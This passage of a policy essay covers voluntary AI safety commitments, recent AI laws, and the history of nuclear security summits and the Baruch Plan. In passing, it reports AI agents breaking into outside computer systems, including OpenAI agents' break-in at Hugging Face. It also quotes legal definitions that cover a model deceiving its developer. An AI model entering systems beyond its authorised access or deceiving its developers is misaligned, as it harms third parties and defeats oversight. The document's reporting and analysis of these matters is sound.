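The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 have been tested more formally. Fifteen companies made these eight commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024. They included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and marking AI-generated sound and images.

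*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the pledges are vague. For instance, they never specify what a company must do to "advance privacy".

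The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores reported there cannot average more than 17.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 percent, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

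A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and most of the commitments did not require publication. This is a flaw in the pledges as much as in the study, because outsiders cannot tell a discreet company from a negligent one. Information sharing has the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute noted that it did not disclose which members had done so or what they had shared.

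High scores are also hard to interpret. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies also do to market them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, the pledges partly recorded what companies were already doing, much as SALT I recorded existing missile launchers.

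### The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was accused of breaking its Seoul commitments over its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in late March 2025, calling it experimental, but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. Critics said this first card lacked detail. In August 2025 some 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that made the accusation. Google maintained that it had honoured its commitments.

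The text does not settle whether Google or its critics were right. Clause I requires companies to assess risks before they deploy a model, and clause VII requires public transparency, but neither sets a deadline for publishing the results. The commitments also do not specify whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as deployed. A company acting in good faith would probably publish its test results on the day of release, so Google's critics had a fair complaint, but there was nobody they could take it to.

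### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. In it, the company promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them, which is close to what all signatories later agreed to in clause IV of the Seoul commitments. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced its binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, including the decision to consider a pause, and explicitly does not commit to following them alone.

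Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence over research and policy. It also said that evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped governments would turn such policies into common rules, but they had been slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards were probably beyond what one company could achieve without government help. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and its framework provides for third-party audits.

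A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. Competition is a serious argument for dropping such a promise, because a player in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier only loses by complying after the others have defected. But rivals already existed in 2023, and the people who wrote the promise were the ones best placed to foresee the pressure. They later withdrew the promise without needing anyone's permission.

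It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. It announced the change and gave its reasons, as the preamble requires. The new policy seems to conflict with clause IV, which makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue development, but no one has the authority to decide whether it does.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". When pledges depend on competitors, one company relaxing its safeguards could lead others to do the same.

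By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that others can verify. None had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Companies cannot settle much of this by themselves, because governments would have to agree to a joint halt across borders and verify it. The companies' retreat from unilateral pledges therefore strengthens the case for some international arrangement, but it does not make one more likely.

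### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Two more pledges followed in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had entered outside computer systems. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball sets out its terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into technical systems. They also promised to accept outside assessment and to have an independent board committee review internal reports on the controls. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, are not among the signatories.

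President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named agencies that would deal with bad actors, including the Department of Justice and the FBI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it would be a natural body to act against a company that breaks a public promise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability and regulation.

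The accord goes further than Seoul in one respect, since a board committee and an outside assessor would be able to see what a company actually does. A truly independent committee could also challenge the chief executive. How much this oversight helps depends on who chooses the assessors and whether they can publish their findings.

French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten participating companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies promised testing by outsiders and mechanisms for shutting models down. Macron said the priorities were independent public evaluation of the most advanced models,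 better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either, nor did Britain and South Korea, whose governments had announced the Seoul commitments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the American accord and the Paris Call. Mistral signed the Paris Call but, as far as the July index shows, had still not published its Seoul framework.

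CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call is too weak to constrain companies. The wording supports this objection, because the signatories agreed on no common limits to risk. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone is required to use it at some point, and the Call lets each company decide when. In Seoul, companies at least promised to write down their risk thresholds.

### From pledge to law

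Meanwhile, legislators in Europe and some American states had begun to turn the voluntary framework into a legal duty. The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025 and also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

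A code of practice spells out the duties in detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has a recognised way to show it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have taken no public position, according to the Future of Life Institute.

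The safety chapter contains a later version of clause IV. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as withholding or withdrawing it. They still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must submit these to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer for breaching the Act, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The Act also lets the Commission order a model off the European market, which could hurt a large developer more than a fine.

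California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more heavily on what companies promise. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and the state can fine them for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Because each company writes its own framework, a vague one carries less legal risk than an exact one. So far the larger developers have published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lack numerical thresholds and clear lines of authority. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers reporting under the Californian and European laws and is separate from the scaling policy that it rewrote.

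New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
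| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The Californian fine would not deter such a company from releasing a valuable model early, although the publicity and the risk of lawsuits might.

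Both American states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If AI agents broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might fall outside the definition, and the laws would then add little to the voluntary pledges.

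No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws by mid-November 2026. New York's law is not yet in force, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only three months, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strictly officials will enforce the laws. The American laws are also at risk because members of Congress have tried to override state AI rules, while Trump still opposes federal legislation that could replace them.

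Older laws have so far had more effect. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A government could therefore stop a release quickly without an AI safety statute or a finding that the company had broken its own framework. OpenAI also faces a class action in California over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on the state's computer fraud law and, Duball reports, argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

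## The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010–2016

Thirteen years before Bletchley, governments began using summits and voluntary pledges to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. President Barack Obama announced the effort in Prague in April 2009, promising to secure all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years. The main worry was highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. Terrorists could not build the plants that make them, but a group that stole enough of either could probably assemble a crude bomb. At one time more than 50 countries held such material, and many guarded it badly.

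Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. It differs from IAEA safeguards, which inspectors use to detect governments diverting material to weapons. Governments have treated security as a national matter and have never accepted compulsory inspections of it, so the summits had to work without inspectors, as the AI summits do.

### House gifts and gift baskets

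Forty-seven countries attended the Washington summit in April 2010. Fifty-three attended in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014, and all of them except Russia returned to Washington in 2016. The United States deliberately kept the guest list short. Gary Samore, who worked on the summits in the Obama administration, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that the administration wanted to focus "on the countries that really count". By their own estimates, the participants controlled almost 98 percent of the world's nuclear material.

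Each summit issued a communiqué that every participant had to accept. The texts were cautious, as they have been at the AI summits, but agreement was still slow. In 2012 several states pressed for stronger language on disarmament and held up the text until the last days before the meeting, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*.

The organisers got around this by also asking each government for its own pledge, known as a "house gift". In 2010, for instance, Ukraine and Mexico promised to get rid of their remaining HEU, and Norway promised $3.3 million for the IAEA's nuclear security fund. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and information security. A country that disliked a gift basket could stay out of it but could not block it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming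 Strangers Bearing Gifts* compares the method to national climate pledges, because each state offers what its circumstances allow and states don't have to agree on common wording.

Between summits, a senior official from each country, called a "sherpa", prepared the texts and briefed the country's leader. At the next summit, governments reported on what they had done, so a leader with nothing to report would have stood out among some fifty others who had something.

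### Pledges kept and uranium removed

Thirty countries made 67 specific pledges at the first summit and completed about 80 percent of them before the second, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) reports that countries carried out over three-quarters of the more than 260 national commitments from the first three summits.

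*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) gives a much larger figure of more than 935 commitments over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. The count draws mainly on governments' progress reports, and its entries range from eliminating HEU to hosting a workshop. Some of these projects were still under way, so the total is not a count of fulfilled commitments.

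The removal of nuclear material is the summits' most solid result. The White House counted more than 50 facilities in 30 countries where governments had removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium, or confirmed that the uranium had been diluted to a grade unsuitable for weapons. The material would have been enough for over 150 bombs. In 2016, two years after promising it, Japan completed the largest removal of the summit process, more than 500 kilograms from a research facility.

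Kutchesfahani and colleagues list fourteen countries that became free of highly enriched uranium (HEU) between December 2010 and August 2017, beginning with Serbia and ending with Ghana. Obama's *Fact Sheet* (2016) on uranium defines "free" as having less than one kilogram left. Ukraine shipped out its last HEU in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. By 2018, only 22 countries still had material that could be used in a weapon.

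The GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) audited part of the record, the US Department of Energy's work under Obama's four-year initiative, and found that the department had met its goals in two of four main activities. It had removed or disposed of roughly 1,600 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, against a goal of 1,201. But it converted only 23 foreign reactors to safer fuel, 11 short of its target, and upgraded protection at 32 buildings in Russia, also 11 short, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 36*. The United States could count the kilograms because it had removed the material itself or confirmed its disposal, but outsiders had no comparable way to check a pledge to improve a country's security culture.

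### How a gift basket became an IAEA document

The IAEA publishes detailed guidance on protecting nuclear material, but no state has to follow it. At The Hague in 2014, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States persuaded 32 other countries to join a statement on strengthening nuclear security implementation. The signatories agreed to "meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations, including through their own regulations. They also agreed to assess themselves, periodically host reviews by foreign experts and act on the advice, and ensure that the people responsible for security were demonstrably competent.

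In October 2014 the Dutch government asked the IAEA to send the text to all its members, and the agency issued it as Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869). This gave the statement no legal force, but it allowed any IAEA member to join, even one not invited to the summits. Jordan joined in November 2015, and China and India followed at the 2016 summit, bringing the total to 38 subscribers. An addendum to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) records that Switzerland joined in 2020.

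The wording is loose. Herbach (2014) points out in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* that, without monitoring, a government could decide its existing arrangements already met the intent of the guidance and declare the pledge fulfilled. He considers the promise to host reviews one of the easiest parts to measure, because it is clear whether a review team came. According to regional figures from Kutchesfahani and colleagues, countries hosted 27 of the IAEA's physical protection reviews from 2010 to 2016. However, the experts come only by invitation, and their findings are confidential unless the host publishes them.

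Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, argues in her contribution to Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that a government can still make the guidance binding at home by writing it into national regulations. Reactor operators then have to obey it, even though the government never accepted an international obligation.

### The amended convention

The summits also helped strengthen an existing treaty. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, mainly covered civil material in international transport. In 2005 its parties adopted an amendment that requires states to protect civil nuclear facilities, as well as material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to criminalize smuggling and sabotage. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, but by 2010 most had not.

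Every summit urged governments to ratify the amendment, and many pledged to do so as one of their house gifts. The Seoul communiqué set a target of entry into force by 2014, which was missed. Nicaragua became the 102nd country to join on 8 April 2016, a week after the last summit. The amendment took effect a month later, according to the IAEA's *Key Nuclear Security Agreement to Enter Into Force on 8 May*.

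Nicaragua had never attended a summit, and neither had most of the other countries that ratified in these years. By mid-2018, non-participants accounted for 52 of the ratifications since the first summit, more than participants did. The treaty may have been gaining support anyway, but the summits probably had some influence on governments they had not invited, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) credits summit countries with seeking out the ratifications that were still missing.

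The amended convention is binding, but it sets only high-level goals and has no verification system. Its parties must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to implement it. The original convention imposed the same duty, but only a small portion of the parties complied, writes Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report. By contrast, nearly all participants submitted a voluntary progress report for every summit they attended. A summit report is easier to fill with good news than a list of laws, but the comparison suggests that governments respond more to an audience of other leaders than to a reporting duty that nobody follows up.

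| Instrument | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House gifts | No | Often, as when a country promises to give up its HEU | Mainly through the state's own report, though removals are easier to confirm | Nobody | Embarrassment at the next summit |
| INFCIRC/869 | No | Partly, for hosting reviews | Only experts whom the state invites | Nobody | Criticism |
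| Amended convention | Yes | In places, but mostly general goals | No verification | A review conference can discuss how states carry it out | No set penalty |

### What the summits left out

Before the 2012 summit, governments rejected a common form for their progress reports, so each chose what to mention. The reports grew longer and more specific, and in 2016 seventeen countries proposed a template, but its use was voluntary. An earlier GAO audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, shows why outside checks would have been useful. It reports that American teams visited nuclear sites abroad 55 times between 1994 and 2010 and found that security met international guidelines only about half the time.

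The summits also dealt almost entirely with civil material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, estimated that military stocks made up 83 percent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. It proposed a gift basket that asked countries with such stocks only to affirm that protecting them was important and to describe what they were doing, but several refused to sign. The amended convention doesn't cover military material either.

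Russia did not attend the last summit, which was a serious loss because it has one of the two largest stocks of weapons-usable material. Nobody could make it attend or answer for its earlier pledges. Holgate says Russia afterwards tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

### After the last summit

The leaders tried to hand over the work by adopting action plans for the IAEA, the United Nations, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships. About 40 countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group to meet every year and follow up on the pledges. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016) criticised the plans for containing few steps beyond what the organisations were already doing.

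The Nuclear Threat Initiative found that progress had slowed even before the series ended. The United States then hoped that ministers would bring new pledges to the IAEA's security conference in December 2016, as leaders had to the summits, but few did. Holgate, writing about two years after the final summit, observed that officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. She also blamed resentment among countries that had been left out, so limiting the guest list, which had made the summits workable, later made it harder to spread their results.

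Consensus has since become harder still. HSToday's *Countries Commit to Strengthening Nuclear Security Amid Concerns About Global Threats* reported that ministers and other representatives of more than 140 countries adopted a declaration at an earlier IAEA conference, but the 2024 conference could not agree on one, according to the European Union (2024). The gift basket proved more durable. At the 2024 conference, the United States sponsored a joint statement on nuclear security and nuclear power, which the IAEA circulated to its members so that others could join, as it had with INFCIRC/869.

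### How much did the summits cause?

Much of the work began long before 2010. The United States started paying to secure and remove Soviet nuclear material in the 1990s and extended these programmes worldwide after the September 2001 attacks. By April 2016, 29 countries had eliminated their HEU, according to Obama's fact sheet. Only eleven of them appear on Kutchesfahani and colleagues' list for the summit years, which implies that the other eighteen had finished earlier. Five of the fourteen countries on the full list never attended a summit.

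The effects of the summits are also hard to separate from those of American money and diplomacy. Many house gifts followed lengthy approaches by US embassies, often with an offer of technical help, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits*. The Congressional Research Service's *Securing Nuclear Materials* (2012) noted that the administration asked Congress for larger budgets to meet its four-year goal. Some of the embassies' offers might have succeeded without a summit.

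The timing of the removals is the best evidence that the summits sped them up. Mexico and Ukraine both got rid of their last highly enriched uranium in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina got rid of its last in April 2016, when the final summit closed. Officials seem to have worked towards the date when their leader would have to report. The White House claimed only that some of the progress would "almost certainly" not have happened without this pressure, which is a reasonable reading of the record.

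The high completion rate proves less than it might seem to, because governments chose their own pledges. Downs and colleagues would expect them to choose things they already meant to do, and the Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether the method mainly produced easy pledges. A training course seems to fit that description, but Japan's agreement to give up 500 kilograms of nuclear material seems more substantial.

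### What the AI summits have copied and what they have not

Like the nuclear summits, the AI summits rely on voluntary texts, high-level attention and the pressure of a summit date. They too leave out military uses, and a major power can stay away or refuse to sign without penalty. The company commitments made in Seoul in 2024 resemble a gift basket, with named signatories and a deadline, but nobody had to report on the Seoul pledges in Paris.

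The nuclear summits brought together a small group of participants who held nearly all the dangerous material. Each government made a pledge and reported on it at the next meeting. The New Delhi AI summit had many more participants and almost nothing for them to report on. The nuclear summits also had the support of an established agency with detailed guidance, and a treaty amendment that needed only more ratifications. The nearest equivalent for AI, the Council of Europe's convention, largely exempts research and testing.

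The nuclear and AI summits differ partly because of the problems they address. Every government at the nuclear summits wanted to keep bombs from terrorists. Research reactors can often run on uranium that is useless for weapons, so a country could give up its highly enriched uranium (HEU) and continue its research. The United States was willing to pay for much of the reactor conversion and HEU removal. An AI developer that gives up a powerful model has no safer substitute of equal value. AI safety also lacks an agreed measure of progress comparable to kilograms of uranium.

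Reporting would be the easiest feature to borrow, because the Swiss hosts could ask for progress reports at the Geneva summit without a treaty or new institution. The nuclear record suggests that most governments would submit them but would stop once the summits ended.

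## From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: how the nuclear agency came about

The IAEA, which supported the nuclear summits, is much weaker than the body the United States first proposed. In June 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs, the United States offered to give up its own once an international authority controlled the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Talks on this offer had failed by the end of the year, and governments took another quarter of a century to agree on the inspections that most countries accept today.

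### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The State Department needed a policy to present there, so it turned to a committee led by Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of their report, which they finished in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider the report the most detailed American plan of the period.

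The Acheson–Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. A country that makes its own reactor fuel is already part of the way to a bomb, and an inspector would have to guess its intentions. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and thorium and have a monopoly on "dangerous" work, meaning work with military applications. Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence. Any plant for making bomb material outside the authority's control would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge its owner's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could seize the ones on theirs.

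The plan relied on a doubtful technology. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" the fuel for national power stations, making it useless for bombs by adding another isotope of the same element. The report itself said that a country with enough engineering skill could reverse the process, and other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made changes. He left mining and refining to private industry, made a survey of the world's uranium one of the authority's first tasks, and added penalties for violations. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech of 14 June, which lists five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to obstructing the authority. The treaty would set the penalties, and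 no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them.

Baruch justified this by how quickly a cheating country could build a bomb. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized the authority's plants might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time, and a veto would block the punishment.

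The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and penalties were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Security Council, with the veto intact, would oversee one committee for exchanging scientific information and another for checking that states kept the agreement.

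Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have made the Soviet Union reveal its uranium resources while the United States went on making bombs, and Washington could then have abandoned the plan after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

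At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the abstentions were enough to kill the plan. According to a US Energy Department history published by its scientific information office, OSTI, the Soviet Union's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Token debate continued into 1948.

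### Why the plan failed

Baruch made the veto the centre of the dispute, but it probably mattered least. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his clause abolishing it "unrealistic". Wallace pointed out that the clause was also unnecessary, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. Abolishing a great power's veto would not make unwilling countries fight it. Baruch had stressed the point so heavily to the American public that he could hardly compromise on it.

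Secrecy did more damage, mainly on the American side. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years, but secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the vote. A government expecting a twenty-year monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. Better information might have made Washington more flexible, but it would not have changed Soviet policy.

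The distrust had causes beyond bad relations between the two governments. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which any monitoring open enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviets had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals and writers argued in the late 1940s for attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons.

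Neither government was negotiating very sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration was talking mainly for propaganda, and that Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise. Stalin had committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, supports the slightly more cautious view that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

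Insincerity fits the outcome best, because both governments were insincere. The monitoring problem helps explain why they were. Neither could see a deal that would leave it safe, so neither tried very hard to find one. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had so many causes that better diplomacy would not have prevented it. They suggest the two sides might have found a symmetric bargain if they had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

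Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson. A country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up, because a recent war and a spectacular new danger had made radical ideas respectable. But the support was shallow, and officials concerned mainly with national power dropped the idea as soon as it seemed to require major sacrifices. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to control in several respects, because private companies lead its development, its risks are less obvious than those of a bomb, and outsiders can less easily verify what a country is doing.

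### Eisenhower's smaller agency

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, and an international monopoly was no longer possible. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the UN, known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The plan did not require governments to disarm or hand over their nuclear plants. The Soviet government at first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons, but it later joined the negotiations without one.

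A conference of governments approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute tasks the agency with spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Technical help gave poorer countries a reason to join, but membership did not oblige them to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Safeguards applied only to projects that the agency assisted and to other activities that states asked it to inspect.

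The Statute also settled the argument over punishment by keeping the veto. If inspectors find a breach, the Board of Governors, which is made up of member governments, can demand a remedy, cut off assistance and report the state to the Security Council. Harsher penalties are up to the Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

The fuel bank never became important, because countries preferred to buy directly from the United States or the Soviet Union. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. During the 1960s it extended them to large reactors and then to plants that process fuel. Inspectors were responsible only for particular plants and materials, so a government could legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one.

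### The treaty's bargain

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both superpowers feared that others would follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards to verify this.

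In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of it. It also obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The treaty is much more precise about inspection than about disarmament. When it took effect, its non-nuclear members had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force. The disarmament clause sets no target, and its only timetable is that the arms race should end "at an early date". The treaty did not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. West Germany and Japan, among others, feared that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain volunteered in 1967 to open their civil plants to inspection too.

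In April 1971, almost 25 years after Baruch's speech, the IAEA's board approved a model for the new agreements. These comprehensive agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities rather than only chosen plants. Finland was the first country to bring one into force, in 1972.

| Step | Date | Years since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch presents the American plan | June 1946 | – |
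| Eisenhower proposes an atomic agency | December 1953 | 7½ |
| IAEA Statute takes effect | July 1957 | 3½ |
| Board approves the first general safeguards rules | January 1961 | 3½ |
| NPT opens for signature | July 1968 | 7½ |
| NPT takes effect | March 1970 | 1½ |
| Board approves the model for comprehensive safeguards | April 1971 | 1 |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes borrowing much of this structure for AI, but accepts that building it could also take decades. That would be slow for a technology whose developers release new models every few months.

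The NPT depended on agreement between the superpowers. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving only the inspection article blank. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that this became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. The timing fits, but a simpler explanation is that the NPT, unlike Baruch's plan, did not require either superpower to admit foreign inspectors.

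In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was shallow for the superpowers, which did not want to give other countries nuclear weapons, and for the many countries that could never have built them. It was deep for a country such as Sweden, which had worked on its own weapon. An AI treaty that covered the leading developers would need inspections in the United States and China, so in this respect it would resemble Baruch's plan more than the NPT.

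### India's test and the suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and for which the United States had provided heavy water. India had never joined the NPT, but it had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful explosion, and at least in India's reading, the promise was not precise enough to rule out such a test.

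Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. France took part, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. The seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to accept safeguards on listed goods and promise not to use them for nuclear explosives, and sellers agreed to be especially careful with technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Since 1992 the group has normally required non-nuclear buyers to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, not just the imported goods.

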